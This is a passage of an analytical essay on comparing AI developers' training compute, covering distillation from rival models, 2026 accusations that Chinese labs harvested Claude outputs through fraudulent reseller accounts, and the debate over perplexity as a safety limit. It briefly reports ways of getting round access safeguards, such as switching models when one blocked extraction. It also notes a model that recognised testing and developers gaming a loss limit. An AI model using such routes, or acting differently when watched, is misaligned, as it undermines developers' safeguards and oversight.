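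A rival's text is valuable because it can include material that is rare on the web, such as worked solutions to hard problems and records of a model using software tools. A follower can buy as much of this material as it can afford, and can check the answers in mathematics or programming and discard the wrong ones. Training on text that a stronger model has rewritten, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments, is a milder version of the same method.

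Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects the main evidence on how much this helps. Its clearest example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek used it to teach several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with these results:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
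| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

These students probably learned from ordinary text that R1 generated. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites DeepSeek's own documentation, which says the team trained them on data from R1. Epoch AI's essay says they learned from R1's full probabilities, but that is probably a mistake.

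The training set had about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. One pass over it takes the 32-billion-parameter student 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. If Alibaba pretrained that model on as much text as Qwen2.5-72B, about 18 trillion tokens, pretraining took about 4,500 times as much compute. So these students mostly show that a teacher can bring out reasoning in an already pretrained model with little further training.

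The apparent saving in pretraining compute depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI finds that on MATH the students match ordinary models trained with several orders of magnitude more compute, but on GPQA they match models trained with only several times more. MATH is a poor measure here because even the 7-billion-parameter student scores within five points of the teacher. On GPQA, where guessing among the four options scores 25 per cent, the smallest student kept only about a fifth of its teacher's advantage over guessing.

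### Several-fold, but less than tenfold

Evidence from broader sets of tests is harder to interpret. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Its training combined distillation with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

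OpenAI's "mini" models are another example. Judging by their speed, Epoch AI thinks they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. But the mini models are clearly worse on some benchmarks.

Epoch AI's essay concludes from this that distillation can probably shrink a tenfold compute gap severalfold but not close it, though it calls this a weak guess. The estimate is for a student that keeps about 95 per cent of its teacher's performance across a broad set of tests. The compute saving can be much larger for a narrow skill.

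Savings in tokens or parameters also overstate the movement along the frontier curve. If a 32-billion-parameter model learns from a teacher and, after 6 trillion tokens, matches an ordinary model of the same size trained on 36 trillion, it saves five sixths of the training compute. But the ordinary model was heavily overtrained, so its extra tokens added little. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the equivalent compute of an ordinary model of this size is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP after 6 trillion tokens and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP after 36 trillion. By that measure, learning from the teacher raised the model's equivalent compute by a factor of 2.3 rather than 6.

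In the running example, a true threefold gain in equivalent compute would close about half of the follower's gap in loss to the leader, and a fivefold gain would close about three quarters.

### Why benchmark scores and loss come apart

No one has shown that training on a rival's text moves the pretraining loss that far. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, whereas distillation usually targets a few skills. If a share w_i of the test tokens belongs to type i, then

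L = Σ w_i·L_i

Suppose worked solutions to hard problems make up a thousandth of the text, and a teacher lowers the follower's loss on them by 0.5 nats. The follower's average loss then falls by 0.0005 nats, which is about half a per cent of its reducible loss and equal to the gain from 3 per cent more compute. Yet its scores in mathematics and science could rise a lot. If the fine-tuning makes it slightly worse at predicting other text, its average loss may even go up.

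A benchmark also scores only the final answer. A pretrained model may already solve a problem in some attempts, and fine-tuning can teach it to use the successful approach more often. Fine-tuning can also teach the model to reason at length before answering. The R1 training examples averaged about 5,000 tokens, so part of the students' improvement probably comes from using far more inference compute per question.

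A student may match a much larger run in competition mathematics but stay close to its base model in knowledge of obscure facts. Unlike an ordinary run, it therefore has no single compute equivalent. Estimates based on a few reasoning tests are likely to exaggerate the follower's progress.

### The 2026 accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models without permission (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). The companies allegedly sent Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the accounts belonged to networks that resell access.

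Anthropic said it had used account and network data to trace the campaigns, in DeepSeek's case to individual researchers. The campaigns mainly targeted coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The alleged scale grew later in the year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese developers:

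| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million | May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
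| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The seventh, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic had already complained about Alibaba in a June letter to US lawmakers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks in that letter.

These counts are hard to convert into training data. Epoch AI's essay uses researcher Nathan Lambert's suggestion that an exchange might contain around 10,000 tokens. At that length, the February figures come to 1.5 billion tokens for DeepSeek, 34 billion for Moonshot and 130 billion for MiniMax. DeepSeek's total is less than half the amount it used to teach the R1 students. MiniMax's is more than 30 times the amount used for R1's students, and Lambert thinks data on that scale could meaningfully improve the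 later stages of a model's training. The Alibaba count would come to 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of the text in a run like DeepSeek-V3's.

But many exchanges didn't produce text for a student to imitate. By Anthropic's account, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which is useful for a different kind of training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help with its research. The number of exchanges is therefore a better measure of access to a teacher than of how much the student gained.

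### Replies and doubts

The sharpest dispute is over Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Chow (2026) points out in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked about training a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusation political or reckless and noted that a model's output isn't under copyright.

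The dates leave time for fine-tuning on Fable's outputs, but not for a new pretraining run. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so training it on 100 billion tokens takes 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about six hours on 4,000 chips of the kind Mistral used for Large 4, running at 30 per cent of their peak speed. Collecting and filtering the data would take longer. According to Uren, Anthropic restored access to Fable in early July, after the US government lifted export controls on it, so some customers had been able to use the model before then.

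China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusations. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), it said that they lacked any evidence and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. If that is right, leaders also learn from followers, though they have less to gain from a weaker model.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further than Anthropic in an advisory that names six firms and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The advisory doesn't show how much worse the firms' models would be without distillation. It mentions "billions of tokens", but these firms pretrain on trillions, so the claim that distillation is the core of their strategy has to depend on the quality of the data.

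Some details of the advisory are also puzzling. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3. They also say Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 for K3, whereas Anthropic's September report says Moonshot's campaign targeted the Opus models and mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, apparently Zhipu's.

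At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). None of these accusations measures how much distillation helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Anthropic has run its own distillation experiments and says that fewer exchanges than these firms collected can bring significant gains, but its report gives no figure.

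The September report alleges that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and that DeepSeek did something similar for selected users. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek didn't answer a request sent outside office hours, according to 林. If this is true, some tests of these companies' online services measured Claude, so researchers who want to know what a follower's training achieved should download the weights and run the model themselves.

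### Breadth and reinforcement learning

Small student models lose breadth first. The mini models often do worse on questions that need a lot of factual recall, and Epoch AI's essay warns that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks. Its author would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. This limit matters less for a follower whose flagship is only a few times smaller than the leader's, like the 312-billion-parameter model in the running example.

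A follower also has to do its own reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores its attempts receive. Lambert argues that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires a lot of this. A teacher's transcripts mainly show what the teacher did in the situations it reached. A student makes different mistakes and reaches situations the transcripts don't cover, especially in long tasks such as software engineering. It has to practise recovering from these situations, which takes compute and a large collection of tasks with reliable scoring.

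A stronger model can reduce this cost but not remove it, because the follower still has to run its own model through the tasks. Several of the alleged campaigns used Claude for this. DeepSeek had it score answers against a rubric, Alibaba used it to help build training environments, and Xiaomi used it to reconstruct the software projects its users had been working on.

A follower also can't easily surpass its teacher by imitating it. Some of Busbridge and colleagues' student models beat their teachers, but under their law a student's loss approaches its teacher's from above. Any lasting lead would have to come from the follower's own data, methods or reinforcement learning. In its essay, Epoch AI similarly expects learning from frontier models to help developers with little compute more than it helps the leaders, but only to catch up.

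### Teachers withheld from the public

The leader decides which models a follower can learn from. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which aren't open to the general public. All the distillation campaigns it describes targeted models on general sale. Suppose the leader's best public model is only as good as a frontier run with a third of the leader's compute. A follower that copied it perfectly would have an equivalent compute of 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and would still face a threefold gap.

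The leader can meanwhile use its private model as a teacher for the smaller models it sells. Busbridge and colleagues find that training a teacher can be worthwhile in this case, because one expensive model serves many students. The leader therefore also gets some of the benefit of distillation, though not for its largest model.

Developers can also make public models harder to learn from. Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and Anthropic can require proof of identity from suspicious accounts. The three US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Such measures work only if other strong models are protected equally well. Anthropic says that when Fable's safeguards hindered Zhipu's attempt to copy its cybersecurity skills, Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model.

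Uren doubts that restrictions short of a ban will stop the trade in access. Chinese customers, including students and ordinary programmers, can buy access to Claude from resellers at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price, partly because the resellers also sell records of the conversations to model developers. Uren argues that the export controls on Fable and Mythos would probably have stopped distillation, but only because they kept almost everyone from using the models.

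## How should two developers with different budgets be compared?

The fairest way to compare two developers is to convert each one's training run to equivalent compute and take the ratio. If the follower has 10^25 FLOP and the leader has 10^26, the ratio stays at ten when both overtrain to the same degree. It rises to about 54 if only the follower trains at a hundred times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, and falls to about 1.8 if only the leader does. The degree of overtraining varies much less than a hundredfold among published flagship models, so differences in recipe, teacher models and later training probably matter more.

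### Converting a run

The conversion starts from a record of each run: active and total parameters, training tokens, unique tokens (and so epochs), any teacher, and the recipe. With these,

C_eq = s·t·C·[R_opt(C)/(R_run + ΔL)]^(1/γ)

R_opt(C) is the frontier's reducible loss, as before. R_run is the reducible loss that the scaling law predicts for the run's model size and training tokens if no text is repeated, and ΔL is the extra loss from repetition. The factor t is the gain from a teacher, and s is the recipe's compute efficiency relative to the recipe used to fit the curve.

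If someone has measured the run's loss on the same text used for the curve, the measured reducible loss replaces R_run + ΔL. Then s and t are no longer needed, because the measured loss already includes their effects.

### The follower and the leader with fresh text

Suppose both developers use the recipe behind the refitted Chinchilla law, so that s is 1, and neither has a teacher. Training at a hundred times the optimal ratio multiplies a run's reducible loss by 1.35 and leaves it with 18 per cent of its compute in equivalent terms. The four combinations are:

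| Who trains at 100 times the optimal ratio | Follower's equivalent compute | Leader's equivalent compute | Ratio | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10 | 0.032 nats |
| Both | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 | 0.043 nats |
| Only the follower | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 54 | 0.065 nats |
| Only the leader | 10^25 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.8 | 0.010 nats |

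When both developers overtrain, their reducible losses each grow by about a third. The gap between those losses therefore also grows by about a third, but their ratio stays the same. A comparison should give both the gap and the ratio.

The ratio of ten in the second row doesn't depend on which published law is right, because the two developers' penalties cancel. The last two rows depend heavily on the choice of law. Across the fits that include very long runs or allow for coupling, a run at a hundred times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters has an effective compute of 6 to 36 per cent of its actual compute. If only the follower overtrains, the leader's effective compute could be 28 to about 170 times the follower's. If only the leader overtrains, it could be 0.6 to 3.6 times the follower's, and at the low end the follower would have the better base model.

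Training at 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters is extreme but plausible. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say frontier models go as high as this, and that developers do it to save inference compute in reinforcement learning and deployment.

### A shared pool of text

A run at a hundred times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters needs ten times as many tokens as a compute-optimal run with the same budget. The follower needs 53 trillion tokens and the leader 164 trillion. If both draw on the same 15 trillion unique tokens, the follower trains for about 3.6 epochs and the leader for about 11.

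The laws for repeated data predict only modest harm from eleven epochs here. Their penalty depends on (R − 1)·N/U, where R is now the number of epochs. This quantity is 0.07 because the leader's overtrained model has only 102 billion parameters. It was 0.40 in the earlier example, where the leader's model was ten times larger. Depending on the study, repetition adds between 0.0002 and 0.003 nats to the leader's loss and almost nothing to the follower's. The ratio falls from 10 to between 8.2 and 9.9.

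That estimate could overstate the leader's advantage. Nobody has tested 11 epochs on a model of this size, and Qin and colleagues' law implies that repeated tokens lose their value quickly at such high ratios. If every repeated token were worthless, both developers would in effect have 15 trillion tokens, and the ratio would be 5.4. It could fall further only if the repeats harmed the model.

### A threefold gain from a teacher

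Suppose the follower also learns from a stronger model, and that this helps as much as tripling its compute would. That is in line with Epoch AI's guess of a severalfold gain.

| Who trains at 100 times the optimal ratio | Ratio with 15 trillion shared tokens | Ratio with shared tokens and a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9.8–10 | 3.3 |
| Both | 8.2–9.9 | 2.7–3.3 |
| Only the follower | 54 | 18 |
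| Only the leader | 1.5–1.8 | Just above 1 |

A student that only imitates its teacher can't be expected to pass it by much, if at all. Imitation can triple the student's equivalent compute only when the teacher has well over three times as much as the student started with. In the last entry, the leader has less than twice the follower's equivalent compute. Simple division would give a ratio of 0.5 to 0.6 and put the follower ahead, but that ratio is probably too low if the leader's model is the teacher.

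All of these figures are illustrations, because they extrapolate the fitted laws far beyond the runs behind them.

### Effects that don't multiply

It is tempting to keep a list of multipliers, one for each departure from the curve, and multiply them together. Some of them interact.

A comparison has to include the effects of repetition and overtraining in the loss before converting it to compute. An added 0.003 nats wastes about 24 per cent of the compute of a leader on the compute-optimal frontier, but only 18 per cent for a leader training at a hundred times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, because the overtrained model has more reducible loss. The penalty also depends on model size, so a factor measured on a model that is large for its data doesn't carry over to a small one.

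A teacher probably helps less as overtraining increases, as Busbridge and colleagues' results suggest. A follower at 1,700 tokens per parameter might therefore gain much less than threefold, which would leave the ratio closer to 54 than to 18.

Text from a teacher also adds to the follower's supply of fresh tokens. An analyst who counts a threefold gain from the teacher and then removes the repetition penalty because the follower has new text may count the same benefit twice. It is safest to measure the loss of the finished run, which includes every interaction, but that is hard to do across companies.

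### Why losses from different developers are hard to compare

Differences between tokenizers are the easiest obstacle to remove. Dividing the loss per token by the average number of bytes per token puts both models on the same scale. A loss of 2 nats per token at five bytes per token is equivalent to 1.6 nats per token at four, because both equal 0.4 nats per byte. Comparisons within one company's series can need the same correction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, passes on a concern that OpenAI's published figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

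The choice of test text is a bigger problem, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. Patel and Han varied the training dataset, so they scored their models on ten benchmarks instead of comparing losses on a single text.

Converting a loss to compute also requires the floor, E, for that text. OpenAI's loss on its own code fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. With the Chinchilla exponent, that fall corresponds to a 12-fold increase in compute if the floor is 0.5, and about an 870-fold increase if it is 0.7. OpenAI could estimate the floor from a series of small runs, but outsiders can't because they have only the losses.

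Finally, companies have reasons to keep losses secret, since competitors can use a base model's loss to judge how good it is before they see any product built on it. Until November 2026, outsiders had almost no loss figures for leading closed models.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, broke with this practice on November 22 by publishing the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed using perplexity, the exponential of the loss, to compare developers and set shared safety standards. Laboratories would agree on perplexity limits and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He argues that benchmarks quickly lose their usefulness, while perplexity has stayed informative. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way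 to limit AI development*, notes that the proposal names no threshold, no safety milestone and no one to check compliance.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he objects to basing a limit on it. The figures below are from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the reply. The scores are on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

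| Model | Loss on the developer's own test | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
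| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's loss and Fable 5.2's come from different tests and have no common scale. Astra's is more than three times Fable's, yet the two models score within three points of each other. The scores aren't strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal settings and OpenAI's in their public settings.

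Kaplan first objects that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it is the weaker model. The order can reverse even within one company in one year, as with Anthropic's August model, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score.

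The second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add other training objectives, or let the test text differ in format from the training text. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the developer would have no commercial reason to avoid these changes. To make a capability score look worse, it would have to sell a weaker product or lie, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie than any of these changes.

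Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to push developers towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. In Anthropic's automated tests, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four related models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the strongest. Kaplan concedes that this is weak evidence, since Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. The more two developers differ in reinforcement learning, the less a comparison of their base models reveals about their products.

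These objections are stronger against using loss as a legal or voluntary limit than against using it as a measurement, because nobody gains by inflating a number that has no consequences. An independent evaluator could avoid the problems of different tokenizers, leaked test passages and private test sets by scoring several companies' base models on newly written text, in bits per byte. Mowshowitz would at first accept figures that can't be compared across companies, because it is already useful to know how loss changes within one model family.

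### A break in one trend but not the other

OpenAI's series also shows that the timing of progress can look very different when measured by loss than by capability. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study by the independent evaluator METR, fit two straight lines to the series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The Epoch Capabilities Index did not speed up nearly as much.

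METR has since hypothesised, in a lightly reviewed research note, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw instead attributes the break to OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years, then applying two years of accumulated research and spare compute within a few months. Toby Ord suspects the break is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out because OpenAI's test set is small.

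If gw is right, a comparison of base models in late 2025 would have made OpenAI look much weaker than its budget implied, but one a year later would not. Capability trends also differ between companies. In a late 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's pace on the index roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The gap between two developers can therefore change a lot from one year to the next even if the ratio of their chips stays the same.

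### A compute efficiency for each model family

One way to deal with different recipes is to give each family of models its own efficiency. If S is a capability score and e_f the efficiency of family f, then

S = a + b·log(e_f·C)

A family with an e_f of 2 needs half as much compute as the reference family to reach the same score. On a graph of score against the logarithm of compute, the families' lines are parallel but shifted sideways. Epoch AI uses a related method on its index, combining the trend in frontier scores with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. Its estimate is for the frontier as a whole, not for each family.

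The weakness of a family efficiency is that it includes the effects of everything the analyst hasn't recorded. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Epoch AI's speculative guess for OpenAI's o1 is 4 × 10^25. On benchmarks where R1 matched o1, R1's family would look ten times as efficient as o1's. Some of that difference could come from a better recipe, some from the benefit of coming second, and some from a teacher. If e_f already includes a teacher's help, multiplying by t as well would count it twice.

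Controlled training separates these causes better. Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using different combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. Separate effects for data and model explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores, so the two gains were mostly independent.

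Multiplied together, they come to 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. A tenfold gap would then grow to 19-fold if the leader's recipe were a year ahead, or shrink to about fivefold if the follower's were. One year of recipe progress therefore matters more than quadrupling the tokens-per-parameter ratio, which wastes only 16 per cent of the compute.

The estimate comes from runs at 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the follower's budget. Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text. They also think better architectures were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, a gain that wouldn't show up in runs this small.

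### Measured gaps in compute and capability

According to an April 2026 essay by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The gap in training compute between American and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically, and so has the gap between closed and open models. In capability, open models have stayed behind the best closed models by a roughly constant amount of time, and Chinese models haven't fallen far behind American ones. These two findings are hardly independent, since many of the leading open models are Chinese.

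Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that the ratio of total compute has stayed about the same, and so the capability gap has too. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of export controls and China's difficulties in making chips.

A developer that spends ten times as much as another doesn't necessarily do training runs that are ten times as large. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. By the 6ND rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Most Claude runs were therefore less than about ten times as large as DeepSeek's, and some may have been only a few times as large. The rest of a big budget goes to experiments, synthetic data, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

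One can convert a time lag into a rough compute ratio. If frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and recipes improve 1.9-fold, effective compute grows about eight- or ninefold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and an equally good recipe would then be about a year behind. The lag of three to six months that DeepSeek gives for DeepSeek-V4 corresponds to a ratio of only 1.7 to 3.

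Teacher models, copied methods and more overtraining by the leader could explain the difference, but so could a flattering choice of benchmarks. The comparison also uses public models, and Anthropic's internal November model scores 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, so a follower is further behind the leader's best model than behind its public ones. If most Claude runs stay below 10^26 FLOP, the growth rate for single runs may also be out of date.

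### Is one curve good enough?

There is a reasonable case for placing both developers on one curve, because equal overtraining cancels out and even unequal overtraining matters little for flagships. Suppose the leader trains at 2.3 times the optimal ratio, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B, and the follower trains at three times the leader's ratio. That is about the largest difference among the published flagships once idle parameters are given some weight. The equivalent budget ratio between the two developers is then 13 instead of 10.

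Recipes also spread between developers. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute, and a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Epoch AI points out that leaders copy followers too, which keeps differences in efficiency from lasting.

The case against comparing developers by training compute rests mainly on improvements made outside pretraining. Three consecutive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss, but their scores rose by more than ten points. Epoch AI also notes that the best American and Chinese models aren't always the ones trained with the most compute, and suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on any one run,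 because better algorithms now contribute more than larger runs.

Much of this disagreement is about which models to compare. A single curve probably gives the ratio to within a factor of two for two base models trained at about the same time with similar recipes. For finished products, it can even give the wrong order, as it does with GPT-4.5 and o3. An analyst comparing products should therefore start from measured capability at a stated inference budget and use training compute to help explain the difference.
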